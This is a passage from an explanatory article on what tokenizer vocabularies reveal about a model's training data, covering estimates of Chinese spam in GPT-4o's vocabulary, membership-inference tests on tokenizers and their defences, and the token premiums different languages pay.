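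A second test compared totals. PoCTrace estimated that 3.13 per cent of the Chinese text in mC4 was polluted, while a check of each token in the corpus gave 2.14 per cent. The estimate was too high by almost half, though it had the right order of magnitude. Estimates for the separate classes of spam were less reliable.

### How much of GPT-4o's data was spam?

For GPT-4o, the team studied a single token instead of estimating a total. It chose the Chinese name of a Japanese adult-film performer because three fragments of the name are also tokens and have no other common use. From the token's ID, 185,946, PoCTrace estimates that the name makes up 0.000085 per cent of the training text. Pages that contain the name consist mostly of other words, so the team used Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, to measure what share of the text on those pages the name takes up. Dividing the first figure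 by the second, the team estimated that these pages make up 0.5 per cent of the training data.

The team then mixed pages of this kind into the Pile, a public, mainly English corpus, and trained a new tokenizer. When the pages made up 0.5 per cent of the mixture, the name received the ID 181,497, close to the real one. The IDs of the three fragments were also close to the real ones. Larger or smaller shares gave clearly different results.

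It is unclear whether the 0.5 per cent is a share of all GPT-4o's training data or only of the Chinese part, because Zhang and colleagues describe it both ways. The experiment with the Pile supports the first reading, because BPE ranks a pair against all the other pairs in the corpus, whatever their language. But Hayase and colleagues estimated that Chinese text made up only 0.8 per cent of GPT-4o's tokenizer corpus. If both figures were right, and the pages were mostly Chinese, pages mentioning one performer would make up more than half of the Chinese text. The estimate for Chinese may be too low, as the one for Hungarian probably was, but it would have to be far too low to make 0.5 per cent of the whole corpus plausible.

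Zhang and colleagues' most striking comparison also needs correcting. They report that the performer's name appears about 2.6 times as often in the training data as a polite Chinese word for "hello". But their formula multiplies each token's frequency by its length in bytes, and the name has five characters while the greeting has two, so length alone produces a factor of 2.5. The name and the greeting have similar token IDs, 185,946 and 188,633, which suggests that they were about equally frequent when BPE created them. Equal frequency would still be odd in a corpus meant to represent Chinese. This finding relies on fewer assumptions than the 0.5 per cent figure because it directly compares two IDs in the same vocabulary, without a model fitted to another corpus.

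### Using several lines instead of one

In 2026 a team with the same first author, Qingjie Zhang, improved how token frequency is estimated from token ID, using a method called Quantile-Guided Density Estimation (QGDE). In a comparison, QGDE estimated mixtures better than the linear program did. Some of the team work on Qwen at Alibaba, a competitor of OpenAI.

Zhang and colleagues first tested whether the cloud of points has the same shape for different corpora. They trained tokenizers on four languages and on four kinds of English text, then measured how well one cloud predicted another on a scale from 0 to 1. English and French scored 0.99, and Japanese and Chinese scored 0.96. Predictions were weaker from English to Japanese (0.78) and from code to Wikipedia. The clouds are similar enough that an investigator can use a public corpus in place of a hidden one, though some substitutes are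 clearly better than others.

PoCTrace's median line marks the middle of the points at each ID but doesn't show how they spread around it. QGDE fits up to 14 lines at different heights and selects the set that passes close to the most known points. With three lines, the best set was the 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles, and 53 per cent of the points lay close to at least one of them. Each extra line helped less, and the gain from the fourteenth was almost zero.

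Each line then gives a candidate frequency for the token's ID. QGDE weights each candidate by how many known points lie near it at similar IDs, and averages the candidates on the logarithmic scale. Suppose three lines predict 2, 4 and 8 occurrences per ten million tokens, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The estimate is 2^0.5 × 4^0.3 × 8^0.2, or about 3.2. It falls below the middle candidate because the lowest line has the most known points near it.

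The table gives the average error, in percent, for hidden corpora made of equal parts of four languages or four kinds of text. The "QGDE, average" column gives the mean result across all line counts from 3 to 14.

| Hidden corpus | Known text | PoCTrace | QGDE, average | QGDE, 14 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four languages | The same languages | 10.5 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Four kinds of text | The same kinds | 24.3 | 7.4 | 4.5 |
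| Four kinds of text | Web pages only | 30.4 | 11.5 | 4.7 |
| Four kinds of text | Code only | 21.1 | 24.3 | 9.3 |

For languages, the error fell to 3.00 per cent with eleven lines and an even mixture of known texts, and to 2.76 per cent with thirteen lines and a mostly French mixture. QGDE did much worse when the investigator knew only one corpus and that corpus was unlike the hidden one. With code as the only known text, its error stayed at 30 per cent or more, worse than PoCTrace's, until it had eleven lines. A varied mixture of known texts avoids most of this problem, and the exact proportions made little difference.

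These percentages probably measure the error in the logarithm of a token's share of the text, rather than in the share itself. Zhang and colleagues label the measure this way in one of the later tests, and the similar size of the other figures suggests that they use it throughout. QGDE also gives neighbouring IDs almost identical estimates, while the true shares of such tokens can differ a good deal, so an average error of 3 per cent in the share itself is hard to believe. For a token that makes up one millionth of a corpus, an error of 3 per cent in the logarithm means the estimate is wrong by a factor of about 1.5, and an error of 24 per cent means a factor of nearly 30.

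QGDE also performed well on two released tokenizers whose training text is public. On SmolLM's tokens, its error was 5.7 to 5.8 per cent, depending on the mixture of known texts, while PoCTrace's was 14 to 20 per cent. On the tokens of Pythia, an open model trained on the Pile, QGDE's error was 4.9 per cent and PoCTrace's was 8 to 9 per cent. The SmolLM test is more realistic because the team used substitutes for all three parts of the training text.

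QGDE works only for BPE vocabularies built in a single run of merges. This excludes Llama 3 and Qwen, whose vocabularies were assembled from several lists. For Qwen, Alibaba added Chinese characters and words to the list OpenAI had used for GPT-4. As far as anyone knows, o200k was built in a single run, but Zhang and colleagues did not test QGDE on it. The only published estimate of the spam in GPT-4o's data still comes from PoCTrace, the less accurate method.

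### Did GPT-4o itself learn from the spam?

The spam may have been in both GPT-4o's tokenizer corpus and its pretraining corpus, or OpenAI may have cleaned the data after building the tokenizer. Sander Land, an engineer at the AI company Cohere who studies faulty tokens, described the second possibility to MIT Technology Review. Developers usually build the tokenizer early, from less filtered data, and keep removing spam during the months they spend training the model.

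The models' behaviour gives some support to this account. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues asked OpenAI's models to repeat Chinese tokens and explain their meaning. GPT-4o repeated 96 per cent of the ordinary tokens but only 54 per cent of the polluted ones. It correctly explained 88 per cent of the ordinary tokens but only 44 per cent of the polluted ones. Eight other models with the same vocabulary, including GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1, showed similar gaps. GPT-4 Turbo, which has the older vocabulary and reads the same phrases in smaller pieces, repeated all of them.

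If the pretraining corpus had contained as much spam as the tokenizer corpus, GPT-4o should have repeated spam tokens about as reliably as ordinary tokens with similar IDs. It repeated them less reliably, which suggests that OpenAI removed much of the spam before training the model. The comparison isn't exact, because the ordinary tokens may have been more frequent on average than the spam tokens.

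Zhang and colleagues instead think the spam appeared in the model's pretraining data but not in the later stages, when developers train it to follow instructions and hold conversations, so the model never learned to use the tokens properly. Their main evidence is that a model given one polluted token tends to produce others. Spam pages list such phrases side by side, so a model trained on these pages would learn to associate them. The lists also provide little context, which could explain why a model fails to learn what a phrase means even when the phrase appears many times in its training data. It is less clear why the model would be unable to repeat the phrase.

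The evidence fits a mixture of the two explanations. GPT-4o could repeat more than half of the polluted tokens, which would have been unlikely if they had never appeared in its training data. GPT-5 also recognises some of these phrases but not others. OpenAI probably removed much of the spam but missed some, and what remained may have included harmless pages, such as lists of words for moderators to block.

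OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions before publication. According to the documentation for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weights models of 2025, their tokenizer is o200k with extra tokens for formatting conversations. OpenAI describes the training data there only in general terms. Counting these phrases in the two corpora would show how much spam OpenAI had collected and how much of it reached the model, but no such count is public.

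## Can a tokenizer show that a particular dataset was used?

The spam tokens in o200k show what kind of page OpenAI collected, but not which websites the pages came from. A website's owner usually wants to know whether the developer used text from that site.

Membership inference means testing whether a developer trained on a particular text or dataset. Data that the developer trained on is called a member, and any other data is a non-member. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) defined the problem for single records in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They trained a program to recognise differences between a model's predictions on its training records and on new ones, and tested it on commercial services from Google and Amazon. With a tokenizer, it makes more sense to test whole datasets, such as all the pages of a website, because one ordinary page rarely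 affects which strings become tokens.

### How to measure a membership test

A membership test gives each candidate a score and flags it as a member if the score is above some threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

The AUC, or "area under the curve", sums up a test's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. A test with a decent AUC can still perform poorly at the low false-positive rate an accusation needs, so researchers also report how many members a test catches when it flags only 1 per cent of non-members.

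### Why it is hard to test the model itself

A model usually predicts text from its training data slightly better than it predicts new text. But some texts are easier to predict than others, so a good prediction proves little unless the investigator knows how well the model would have done without training on the text. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can find this out for a commercial model. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the training data and could not afford to train the model again, so they cannot put a limit on the false-positive rate.

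Many studies have used texts published after the model's training as known non-members, but newer texts also differ from older ones in topic and wording. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that "blind" methods, which never use the model, can beat published tests on such data. When *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched members and non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality, the best of 18 tests reached an average AUC of only 0.68.

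Better comparisons help only to a limited extent. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models, with up to a billion parameters each, to learn how scores differ with and without a given text in the training data. When a model had seen its training data only once, as is common, the AUC stayed below 0.7.

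Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) made an even better comparison in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated one stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, and inserted one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. They then compared the result with the original model, which was trained on the same data in the same order but without the insertions. For new documents inserted once, the AUC was 0.767, but the test identified only 3.8 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

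Collections were much easier to detect than single documents. With 13 matched pairs, a statistical test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on the chosen documents. The documents used for comparison, which were not in the training data, must come from the same field. Training on many similar papers also made it easier for the model to predict scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues had never inserted into the training data, and this effect was larger than that of inserting a particular paper.

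### Training tokenizers with and without the dataset

Training a tokenizer takes far less computation than training a model. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a tokenizer with a 200,000-token vocabulary on their data in about a minute and a half. An investigator can therefore train many shadow tokenizers, some with the candidate dataset and some without, and check which group the developer's tokenizer resembles more. Tong and colleagues presented this work, the first of its kind, at USENIX Security in August 2026.

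Suppose the candidate dataset is the forum from the toy corpus, where one busy member has the username "zq". The investigator collects text resembling the developer's likely training data from many other websites. The investigator then draws a random sample of these sites, trains one tokenizer on the sample plus the forum and another on the sample alone, and repeats this with new samples. Tong and colleagues used 96 of these shadow tokenizers in all.

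Most tokens, such as " the", appear in both groups and don't help show whether the forum was used. The investigator discards every token that occurs in at least one shadow tokenizer from each group. The remaining "distinctive" tokens appear only in tokenizers trained with the forum or only in those trained without it. The investigator also removes the discarded tokens from the vocabulary under study, which this literature calls the target.

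The next step is to compare the target's remaining tokens with those of each shadow tokenizer, using the Jaccard index. This is the number of tokens that two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either. If J(with) and J(without) are the average indices for the two groups, the score is

score = 1/2 + J(with)/2 − J(without)/2

Suppose the target's three remaining tokens are "zq", "vrx" and "hep". Of two shadow tokenizers trained with the forum, one has "zq" and "vrx", which gives an index of 2/3, and the other has only "zq", which gives 1/3. Their average is 1/2. If the shadow tokenizers trained without the forum have none of the three, their average is 0 and the score is 0.75, whereas a score of 0.5 would be evidence for neither answer.

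Tong and colleagues call this method vocabulary overlap. They first tried comparing merge order, using a standard measure of how similarly two lists rank the same items, but this failed because adding one website hardly changes the order of a long merge list.

### A cheaper version based on frequency

Training 96 shadow tokenizers took more than two hours, and comparing them with a 200,000-token target for all the candidate websites took over three hours more. Tong and colleagues also developed a faster method that looks for a token that would probably not exist without the candidate dataset. This method needs only one shadow tokenizer and finishes the comparisons in under half an hour.

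The investigator scores each token by multiplying two estimates. The first is the share of the token's occurrences that fall in the candidate dataset, judged from a sample of similar text. The second is the token's rarity in the hidden corpus, measured as the negative logarithm of its frequency. The investigator can't observe this frequency, so they estimate it from the token's place in the merge list, much as researchers did for the spam in GPT-4o's data.

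For example, suppose "zq" makes up one ten-millionth of the corpus and 90 per cent of its known occurrences are on the forum. Using the natural logarithm, its rarity is 16.1, so its score is 0.9 × 16.1, or 14.5. A common word that makes up a thousandth of the corpus has a rarity of 6.9, and if 0.1 per cent of its known occurrences are on the forum, its score is 0.007.

The dataset's score depends only on its highest-scoring token, so a single token is enough to identify a dataset that was used in training. This also means that a coincidence can cause a false alarm. For example, a brand name might seem unique to a company's website if the investigator's sample leaves out the shops that sell the brand.

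### Results on 4,133 websites

Tong and colleagues took about 1.68 million pages from 4,133 websites in C4, a public collection of web text, and treated each site as a dataset, with about 400 pages per site on average. They trained the target tokenizers on a random half of the sites, with vocabularies of 80,000 to 200,000 tokens. The random split avoids the problem that undermined many tests of full models. A program given only the words on each site could hardly tell members from non-members (AUC 0.513).

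| Method | AUC, 80,000 tokens | AUC, 200,000 tokens | Members caught at 1% false positives, 200,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge order | 0.493 | 0.495 | 0.9 |
| Compression | 0.507 | 0.509 | 0.8 |
| Frequency | 0.610 | 0.740 | 27.9 |
| Vocabulary overlap | 0.693 | 0.771 | 34.6 |

The compression method, which checks how few tokens a site's text needs, did no better than chance because a few hundred pages have too little influence on the vocabulary. The two methods based on unusual tokens worked, and worked better with larger vocabularies. Larger vocabularies include rarer strings, some of which are there because of a single site.

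Sites with more pages were easier to detect. For those with 800 to 1,200 pages, vocabulary overlap reached an AUC of 0.882 with the largest vocabulary and identified 62.5 per cent of members at a 1 per cent false positive rate. The reported rates for this group are all multiples of one eightieth, so it probably had only 80 members. If it had a similar number of non-members, a single site would determine the 1 per cent threshold.

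These methods normally can't detect a single document. However, Tong and colleagues detected every document in which they had planted an invented string, called a canary, 40 times. Canaries avoid the difficulty that Zhang and colleagues found in tests of full models. If the owner picks the canary at random from a large set, the chance of a false alarm depends on the size of the set, so estimating it doesn't require knowing the developer's other data.

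Eight letters can form about 209 billion different strings. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens can contain at most 200,000 of them, so the chance that it includes a randomly chosen canary by accident is at most about one in a million. This assumes that nobody else has copied the string. The owner must also publish the canary before the developer builds the tokenizer, and often enough for it to become a token. Adding a canary to a dataset later can't show whether an existing tokenizer was built from it.

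### Why rare strings carry the evidence

Jain and colleagues explain these results with a simple model. A string becomes a token if its count in the whole tokenizer corpus reaches a threshold that depends on the vocabulary size. If the developer used the candidate dataset, the string's occurrences in that dataset add to the count. A token is evidence that the dataset was used to the extent that the string might have missed the threshold without those occurrences.

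Suppose the threshold is 60 and "zq" occurs 50 times on the forum. Without the forum, the rest of the corpus would have to contain "zq" at least 60 times for it to become a token. With the forum, 10 times would be enough. If the shadow data put the chance of this at 2 per cent without the forum and 70 per cent with it, "zq" is 35 times as likely to be in the vocabulary if the forum was included. Its absence would be weaker evidence that the forum was not included, since that is only about three times as likely without the forum as with it (98 per cent against 30). The word " the" would be a token in either case, so its presence isn't evidence either way.

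If tokens were independent, the best possible test would multiply these ratios together for all the strings in the dataset. They are not quite independent, because the vocabulary has a fixed size, so each token included leaves less room for others, and because BPE builds long tokens out of shorter ones. But this simplified test still shows that the tokens that matter most are frequent in the candidate dataset and rare elsewhere.

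It also explains why merge order doesn't help with a single website. A site's main effect is to push a few rare strings over the threshold, which an investigator can see from the presence of the tokens alone.

For this reason, hiding the merge order would not protect a developer here, although it does protect against data mixture inference. In principle, an investigator could even use Anthropic's token-counting service to check whether a forum's unusual strings are single tokens in Claude's private vocabulary.

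The team's own test, RTAM-Fusion, bases a score on the model and needs only 8 to 20 shadow tokenizers. It tokenizes the candidate dataset with the target tokenizer and measures what share of the tokens are rare, meaning that few shadow vocabularies contain them. It then subtracts the average share found with shadow tokenizers trained without the dataset. If 0.3 per cent of the forum's tokens are rare under the target tokenizer and 0.1 per cent under those shadow tokenizers, the difference is 0.2 points. The subtraction corrects for some sites using more unusual words than others, whether or not the tokenizer was trained on them. The final score combines this difference with two similar measures, one for the average rarity of the site's tokens and one for its rarest token.

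The team used the same websites and vocabulary sizes as the earlier study.

| Vocabulary | AUC, RTAM-Fusion | AUC, vocabulary overlap | Members caught, RTAM-Fusion (%) | Members caught, vocabulary overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0.750 | 0.693 | 23.5 | 26.8 |
| 110,000 | 0.788 | 0.718 | 25.6 | 28.8 |
| 140,000 | 0.816 | 0.736 | 27.0 | 29.7 |
| 170,000 | 0.848 | 0.761 | 32.8 | 32.5 |
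| 200,000 | 0.875 | 0.771 | 36.8 | 34.6 |

The last two columns are for a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. RTAM-Fusion ranks the sites better than vocabulary overlap at every vocabulary size, but at this strict threshold it detects fewer members when the vocabulary has 140,000 tokens or fewer. Jain and colleagues attribute this to the small number of very rare tokens in small vocabularies. They took the figures for vocabulary overlap from the earlier study and did not rerun the method, so the two-point advantage at 200,000 tokens may be due to chance, though the gain of 0.10 in AUC is too large to be.

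### Can a developer remove the traces?

The obvious defence is to delete rare tokens before publishing the tokenizer. Tong and colleagues removed every token that occurred fewer than 64 times in the training text. At the largest vocabulary size, this lowered the AUC of vocabulary overlap from 0.771 to 0.717 and the share of members detected from 34.6 to 26.5 per cent. The tokenizer lost little efficiency, since the average token in a sample of English Wikipedia text became only about half a per cent shorter.

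A defence may look stronger than it is if the attacker doesn't respond to it. Jain and colleagues therefore tested several defences against attackers who knew about them and adapted. The table gives the best result that such an attacker achieved against vocabularies that started with 200,000 tokens.

| Defence | AUC for an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|
| Delete tokens that point to member sites | 0.694 |
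| Delete tokens with fewer than 64 occurrences | 0.761 |
| Delete tokens with fewer than 256 occurrences | about 0.59 |
| Choose merges partly at random | 0.71 |
| Limit how much each site adds to the counts | 0.725 |

Deleting the tokens that pointed to member sites lowered the original test's AUC to 0.548, close to guessing. But text from a site that had relied on those tokens then split into more tokens than expected, and an attacker who measured this extra splitting raised the AUC to 0.694. Limiting each site's contribution worked almost perfectly with a vocabulary of 12,000 tokens (AUC 0.523) but poorly with 200,000. The strongest defence, deleting every token with fewer than 256 occurrences, removed about 115,000 of the 200,000 tokens.

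The defences would work better against a cautious accuser than these AUC figures suggest. After rare tokens were deleted, RTAM-Fusion identified only about 13 to 16 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, fewer than vocabulary overlap did. This defence removes the near-unique tokens that justify a confident accusation, so it might be useful to a developer who worries more about lawsuits than about statistical leaks.

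### What does a positive result mean?

At 200,000 tokens and without any defence, RTAM-Fusion catches 36.8 per cent of members and wrongly flags 1 per cent of non-members. The chance that a flagged site is a member depends on both of these rates and on the base rate, which is the share of members among the sites being tested. A 1 per cent false-positive rate therefore does not mean that a flagged site has a 99 per cent chance of being a member. The table shows what would happen with 10,000 candidate sites.

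| Share of members among candidates | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Flagged sites that are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,840 | 50 | 97% |
| 5% | 184 | 95 | 66% |
| 1% | 37 | 99 | 27% |

If p is the share of sites that are members, the share of accusations that are correct is 0.368p / (0.368p + 0.01(1 − p)). The experiments set p at 50 per cent by design. It may be much lower for an investigator who checks thousands of websites against a commercial tokenizer, and at 1 per cent nearly three out of four accusations would be false.

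The base rate for a real tokenizer is hard to estimate. Many developers start from the same public crawls of the web, so a large site may well be in their collections. But a developer may have built the tokenizer from a small sample of its collection. Other evidence, such as records of the developer's crawler visiting the site, could justify a higher starting estimate.

A negative result is much weaker evidence. The test misses 63 per cent of members, so if half the candidates are members, a site it doesn't flag still has a 39 per cent chance of being one.

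Banaei and colleagues did the same calculation for single documents and a full language model. Even with their ideal comparison model, only 17 per cent of flagged documents would be members at a base rate of 5 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for websites and tokenizers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a website provides hundreds of pages of evidence.

A stricter threshold makes each accusation more likely to be correct. Tong and colleagues report that their methods identify nearly 10 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent. If that rate is right, about 91 per cent of flagged sites would be members, even if only 1 per cent of all the sites tested were. But the experiment had only about 2,070 non-members, so a rate of 0.01 per cent means the test flagged none of them. The true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.15 per cent, in which case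 only about 40 per cent of flagged sites would be members.

Someone who publishes a list of suspected sites should also control the share of false accusations on it. In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) provide a procedure for this and test it on language models. The procedure requires a set of similar texts known not to be in the training data. For a commercial tokenizer, an investigator usually has no such set and must use shadow tokenizers to estimate how non-members would score.

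### From the experiments to commercial tokenizers

The accuracy of those estimates depends on the shadow tokenizers. The investigator has to know how the developer trained the tokenizer, including how it splits text into words, and must have similar text to train on. To test the second requirement, Tong and colleagues trained the target tokenizer on the Pile and the shadow tokenizers on C4. The AUC of vocabulary overlap was 0.757, almost as high as in the main experiment, but the share of members caught at 1 per cent false positives fell from 34.6 to 21 per cent.

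Both teams worked mainly with English websites and BPE. Tong and colleagues also tried unigram tokenizers, which choose their vocabulary differently, and got an AUC of about 0.76. There is no comparable evidence for other languages. Whole phrases from a Chinese site can become tokens, as happened with the spam in o200k, so the results might be quite different for Chinese.

The size of the corpus may be the biggest obstacle. The target tokenizers in these experiments were trained on roughly 840,000 pages, and more than half of the 200,000 tokens occurred fewer than 256 times. In a corpus a hundred times larger with the same mixture of text, a string would need about a hundred times as many occurrences to become a token. A site with 400 pages could seldom add enough occurrences to affect whether a string becomes a token, though a large forum still might. Tong and colleagues expect tokenizers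 to reveal more about their training data as vocabularies grow, but this holds only if corpora do not grow faster than vocabularies.

They also argue that commercial tokenizers contain enough distinctive tokens for their methods to work. When they compared the first 120,000 tokens of several commercial vocabularies, no two had a Jaccard index above 0.385. But these differences could come from the mix of languages or the rules for splitting words, so they don't show that individual websites left a trace.

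The best-known possible traces of this kind are the Reddit usernames in OpenAI's vocabularies. They suggest that Reddit was a source, but nobody has published a false-positive rate for that inference. Even if the inference is correct, it shows only that Reddit was in the tokenizer corpus, which may not be enough to establish what a developer must disclose about the model's training data.

Repeating the experiments takes about 24 hours on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, according to Tong, Du and colleagues (2026) in *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix*. The methods could therefore be tried on open tokenizers such as Pythia's, whose training text is public. Neither team has done this, so the error rates for released tokenizers remain unknown.

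## What does a vocabulary say about a model's languages and functions?

A language can account for thousands of tokens in a vocabulary, whereas a single website leaves at most a few rare strings. An outsider can judge how well a tokenizer covers a language by tokenizing some text and counting the tokens. The special tokens that developers add by hand are even easier to interpret, because many have names that describe their purpose. Both kinds of evidence show what a developer prepared the model for, though the model may still do those things poorly or do others well.

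### Counting tokens for the same text

The usual way to measure coverage is to count the tokens in translations of the same text. The research group CLEAR gives an example in *The Tokenizer Tax* (2026): a sentence that takes 13 tokens in English takes 26 in Malayalam, a language of southern India, and 78 in Amharic, the working language of Ethiopia's federal government. Dividing by the English count gives each language's token premium, which is 2 for Malayalam and 6 for Amharic. For a larger collection, researchers add up the tokens of all the sentences before dividing:

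premium = total tokens in the language / total tokens in English

Amharic letters, like Hindi ones, take up three bytes each, so a tokenizer that has learned no Amharic merges uses three tokens per letter.

A high premium could also mean that the language needs longer texts to say the same thing. Silfverström (2026), in *The Nordic token tax*, checked this for the company Klang by sending 3,000 sentences through the newest models from nine developers. The Swedish translations were within 0.2 per cent of the English originals in character count, yet took 32 to 68 per cent more tokens. Viking, an open model built for Nordic languages, needed only about 5 per cent more. The premium for Swedish therefore comes almost entirely from the vocabularies.

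Comparing premiums between tokenizers can mislead, because each premium is measured against the tokenizer's own English count. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, the tokenizer for Claude 4.7 and 4.8 averages 3.1 characters per token in English, while most others average 4.2 to 4.8. Claude's tokenizer would use 1.5 times as many tokens for English as a tokenizer that averages 4.65, so a premium of 2 with Claude would mean as many tokens as a premium of 3 with the other tokenizer. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) deals with this by also dividing every tokenizer's counts by GPT-4o's count for English.

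Some studies instead compare tokens per word, but languages differ in how much they put into a word. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports that with o200k, Yoruba, a language of Nigeria, takes 1.85 times as many tokens per word as English, and Amharic 7.36 times. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) compares total tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and reports ratios of 3.14 for Yoruba and 6.8 for Amharic. The two papers used different texts, but Amharic also packs a lot of grammar into each word, while Yoruba spreads it over many short ones. *The African Language Tax* treats the ratio of tokens per word as the ratio of costs, which is correct only if a translation has as many words as the original.

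### How much depends on the script?

Somide's data include a natural experiment that avoids this problem, because Bambara, a language of Mali, is written in two scripts. With o200k, Bambara in the Latin alphabet takes 1.98 times as many tokens per word as English, while Bambara in N'Ko, a script invented in 1949, takes 8.92 times as many. Since the language is the same, the difference comes from the script and from how little N'Ko text the tokenizer corpus contained.

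Languages that use a common script can benefit from text in other languages. Asturian, a small Romance language of northern Spain, is absent from Common Crawl but still takes few tokens, according to IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on CLEAR's study. Asturian uses the Latin alphabet and shares many word parts with Italian and other relatives that the data cover. Câmara reports a similar benefit for Tucano, a Brazilian model with a vocabulary built from Portuguese text. Its premiums for Guarani and Quechua, two Indigenous languages unrelated to Portuguese, are about 24 per cent below the lowest among six widely used vocabularies. Câmara thinks that spelling borrowed from Spanish and Portuguese may explain part of this. But each premium is relative to Tucano's own English count, and Tucano handles English poorly, needing 36 per cent fewer tokens for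 the Declaration in Portuguese than in English. The low premiums so don't show that Tucano needs fewer tokens for Guarani or Quechua than the other vocabularies do.

A low premium is therefore weak evidence that the developer collected text in that language. A high premium is better evidence that the developer collected little, though script and spelling also affect the premium. Yoruba, for example, uses the Latin alphabet but marks tones with accents. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) compared translations of a set of programming lessons and found that, with GPT-4o's vocabulary, Yoruba had the highest premium of the languages tested, above Hindi, Tamil and Arabic.

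### Counting the tokens in each script

An investigator can also sort the vocabulary itself by script, without using translations. This works well for a script that belongs mainly to one language, such as Korean, but helps little with the hundreds of languages that share the Latin alphabet. Distinctive letters are more useful for those languages. Silfverström found that the vocabulary of the French company Mistral has about 50 per cent more entries with letters such as é and ç than OpenAI's, but about as many with the Nordic letters å, ä and ö. Viking's has almost ten times as many entries with the Nordic letters. The Mistral result fits the token counts, in which the company's newest model has a slightly higher premium for Swedish than its American rivals.

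*Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) counts how many different tokens a tokenizer uses on two megabytes of text in each language. On Chinese text, the tokenizer of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used about 42,000 different tokens, and GPT-2's used about 6,500. GPT-2's count overstates its coverage of Chinese. Its tokenizer was trained almost entirely on English text, so most of the 6,500 tokens must be fragments of characters, or English words and numbers that occur on Chinese web pages.

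Not every Chinese token helps with ordinary Chinese. By the earlier count, nearly half of the long ones in o200k are spam or other polluted phrases. Token counts on normal text are a better measure of coverage because entries that the text never uses don't affect them.

Gubler advises against comparing languages on most of these measures, because two megabytes of text hold far fewer letters in Hindi than in English. Comparing tokenizers on the same text is safer. For Hindi, the average token covers 9.3 bytes with Gemma 3's tokenizer and 1.7 with GPT-2's. For programming languages, Llama 3.1, Kimi K2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are almost equally efficient, while GPT-2 lags by 29 to 51 per cent, so efficiency on code no longer distinguishes modern developers.

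### What newer vocabularies changed

Two studies from 2023 made these differences widely known. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others for the same text. Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, compared 22 languages and concluded that speakers of many of them paid more for worse results. They also tended to live in regions where the services were already less affordable.

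Newer vocabularies have improved some languages far more than others. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* puts the premium for Hindi at 4.78 with GPT-4's vocabulary and 1.57 with o200k. The premium for Marathi, which uses the same script, fell from 5.04 to 1.82. This matches Hayase and colleagues' estimate that the non-English share of OpenAI's tokenizer corpus rose from 3 to 39 per cent. But Somide's figures for Africa, which compare tokens per word with English, are more mixed.

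| Language and script | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Llama 4 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa (Latin) | 1.74 | 1.35 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Yoruba (Latin) | 2.55 | 1.85 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Amharic (Ethiopic) | 9.68 | 7.36 | 3.05 | 2.47 |
| Bambara (N'Ko) | 8.82 | 8.92 | 8.86 | 8.73 |

OpenAI's newer vocabulary is the best of the four for Hausa and Yoruba but has improved little for Amharic. Gemma 4's vocabulary shows that Amharic doesn't have to need so many tokens. All four vocabularies do about equally badly on N'Ko because none of them includes much of the script.

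Roy and colleagues found a premium of 1.56 for Bengali with GPT-4o's vocabulary, but about 4.5 with the open models Qwen2.5 and Mistral. They suggest that commercial providers have invested more in languages other than English than the makers of open-weights models have. But the contrast depends on which open models are compared. The open model gpt-oss splits text exactly as GPT-4o does, and Gemma 4, also open, has the lowest average premium for African languages among the 11 tokenizers in Somide's main comparison.

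*Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett et al., 2025) found that a larger vocabulary does not by itself remove the gaps between languages. Choosing a suitable vocabulary size for each language reduced them, as did letting merges cross the spaces between words. Adding tokens to an existing vocabulary may help only a little. In *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026), adding 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's vocabulary lowered the French premium only from 1.56 to 1.43.

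No developer has closed the gaps between languages. Every model in Silfverström's test, including GPT-6.1 and Gemini 4, used at least 30 per cent more tokens for each of four Nordic languages than for English. *M-GATE* found that Google's tokenizer needed 3.4 times as many tokens for its worst script as for English, while the tokenizers of Mistral and the chip maker NVIDIA needed about 13 times as many for Khmer, the language of Cambodia.

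### Price, speed and usable context

Companies charge for their models by the token, so a premium of 4 makes the same content four times as expensive at the same price per token. It also makes answers slower, because a model generates one token at a time. And it means less content fits in the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process in one conversation. By Somide's count, a window of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 words of English. At a premium of 4, it would hold the equivalent of about 26,000.

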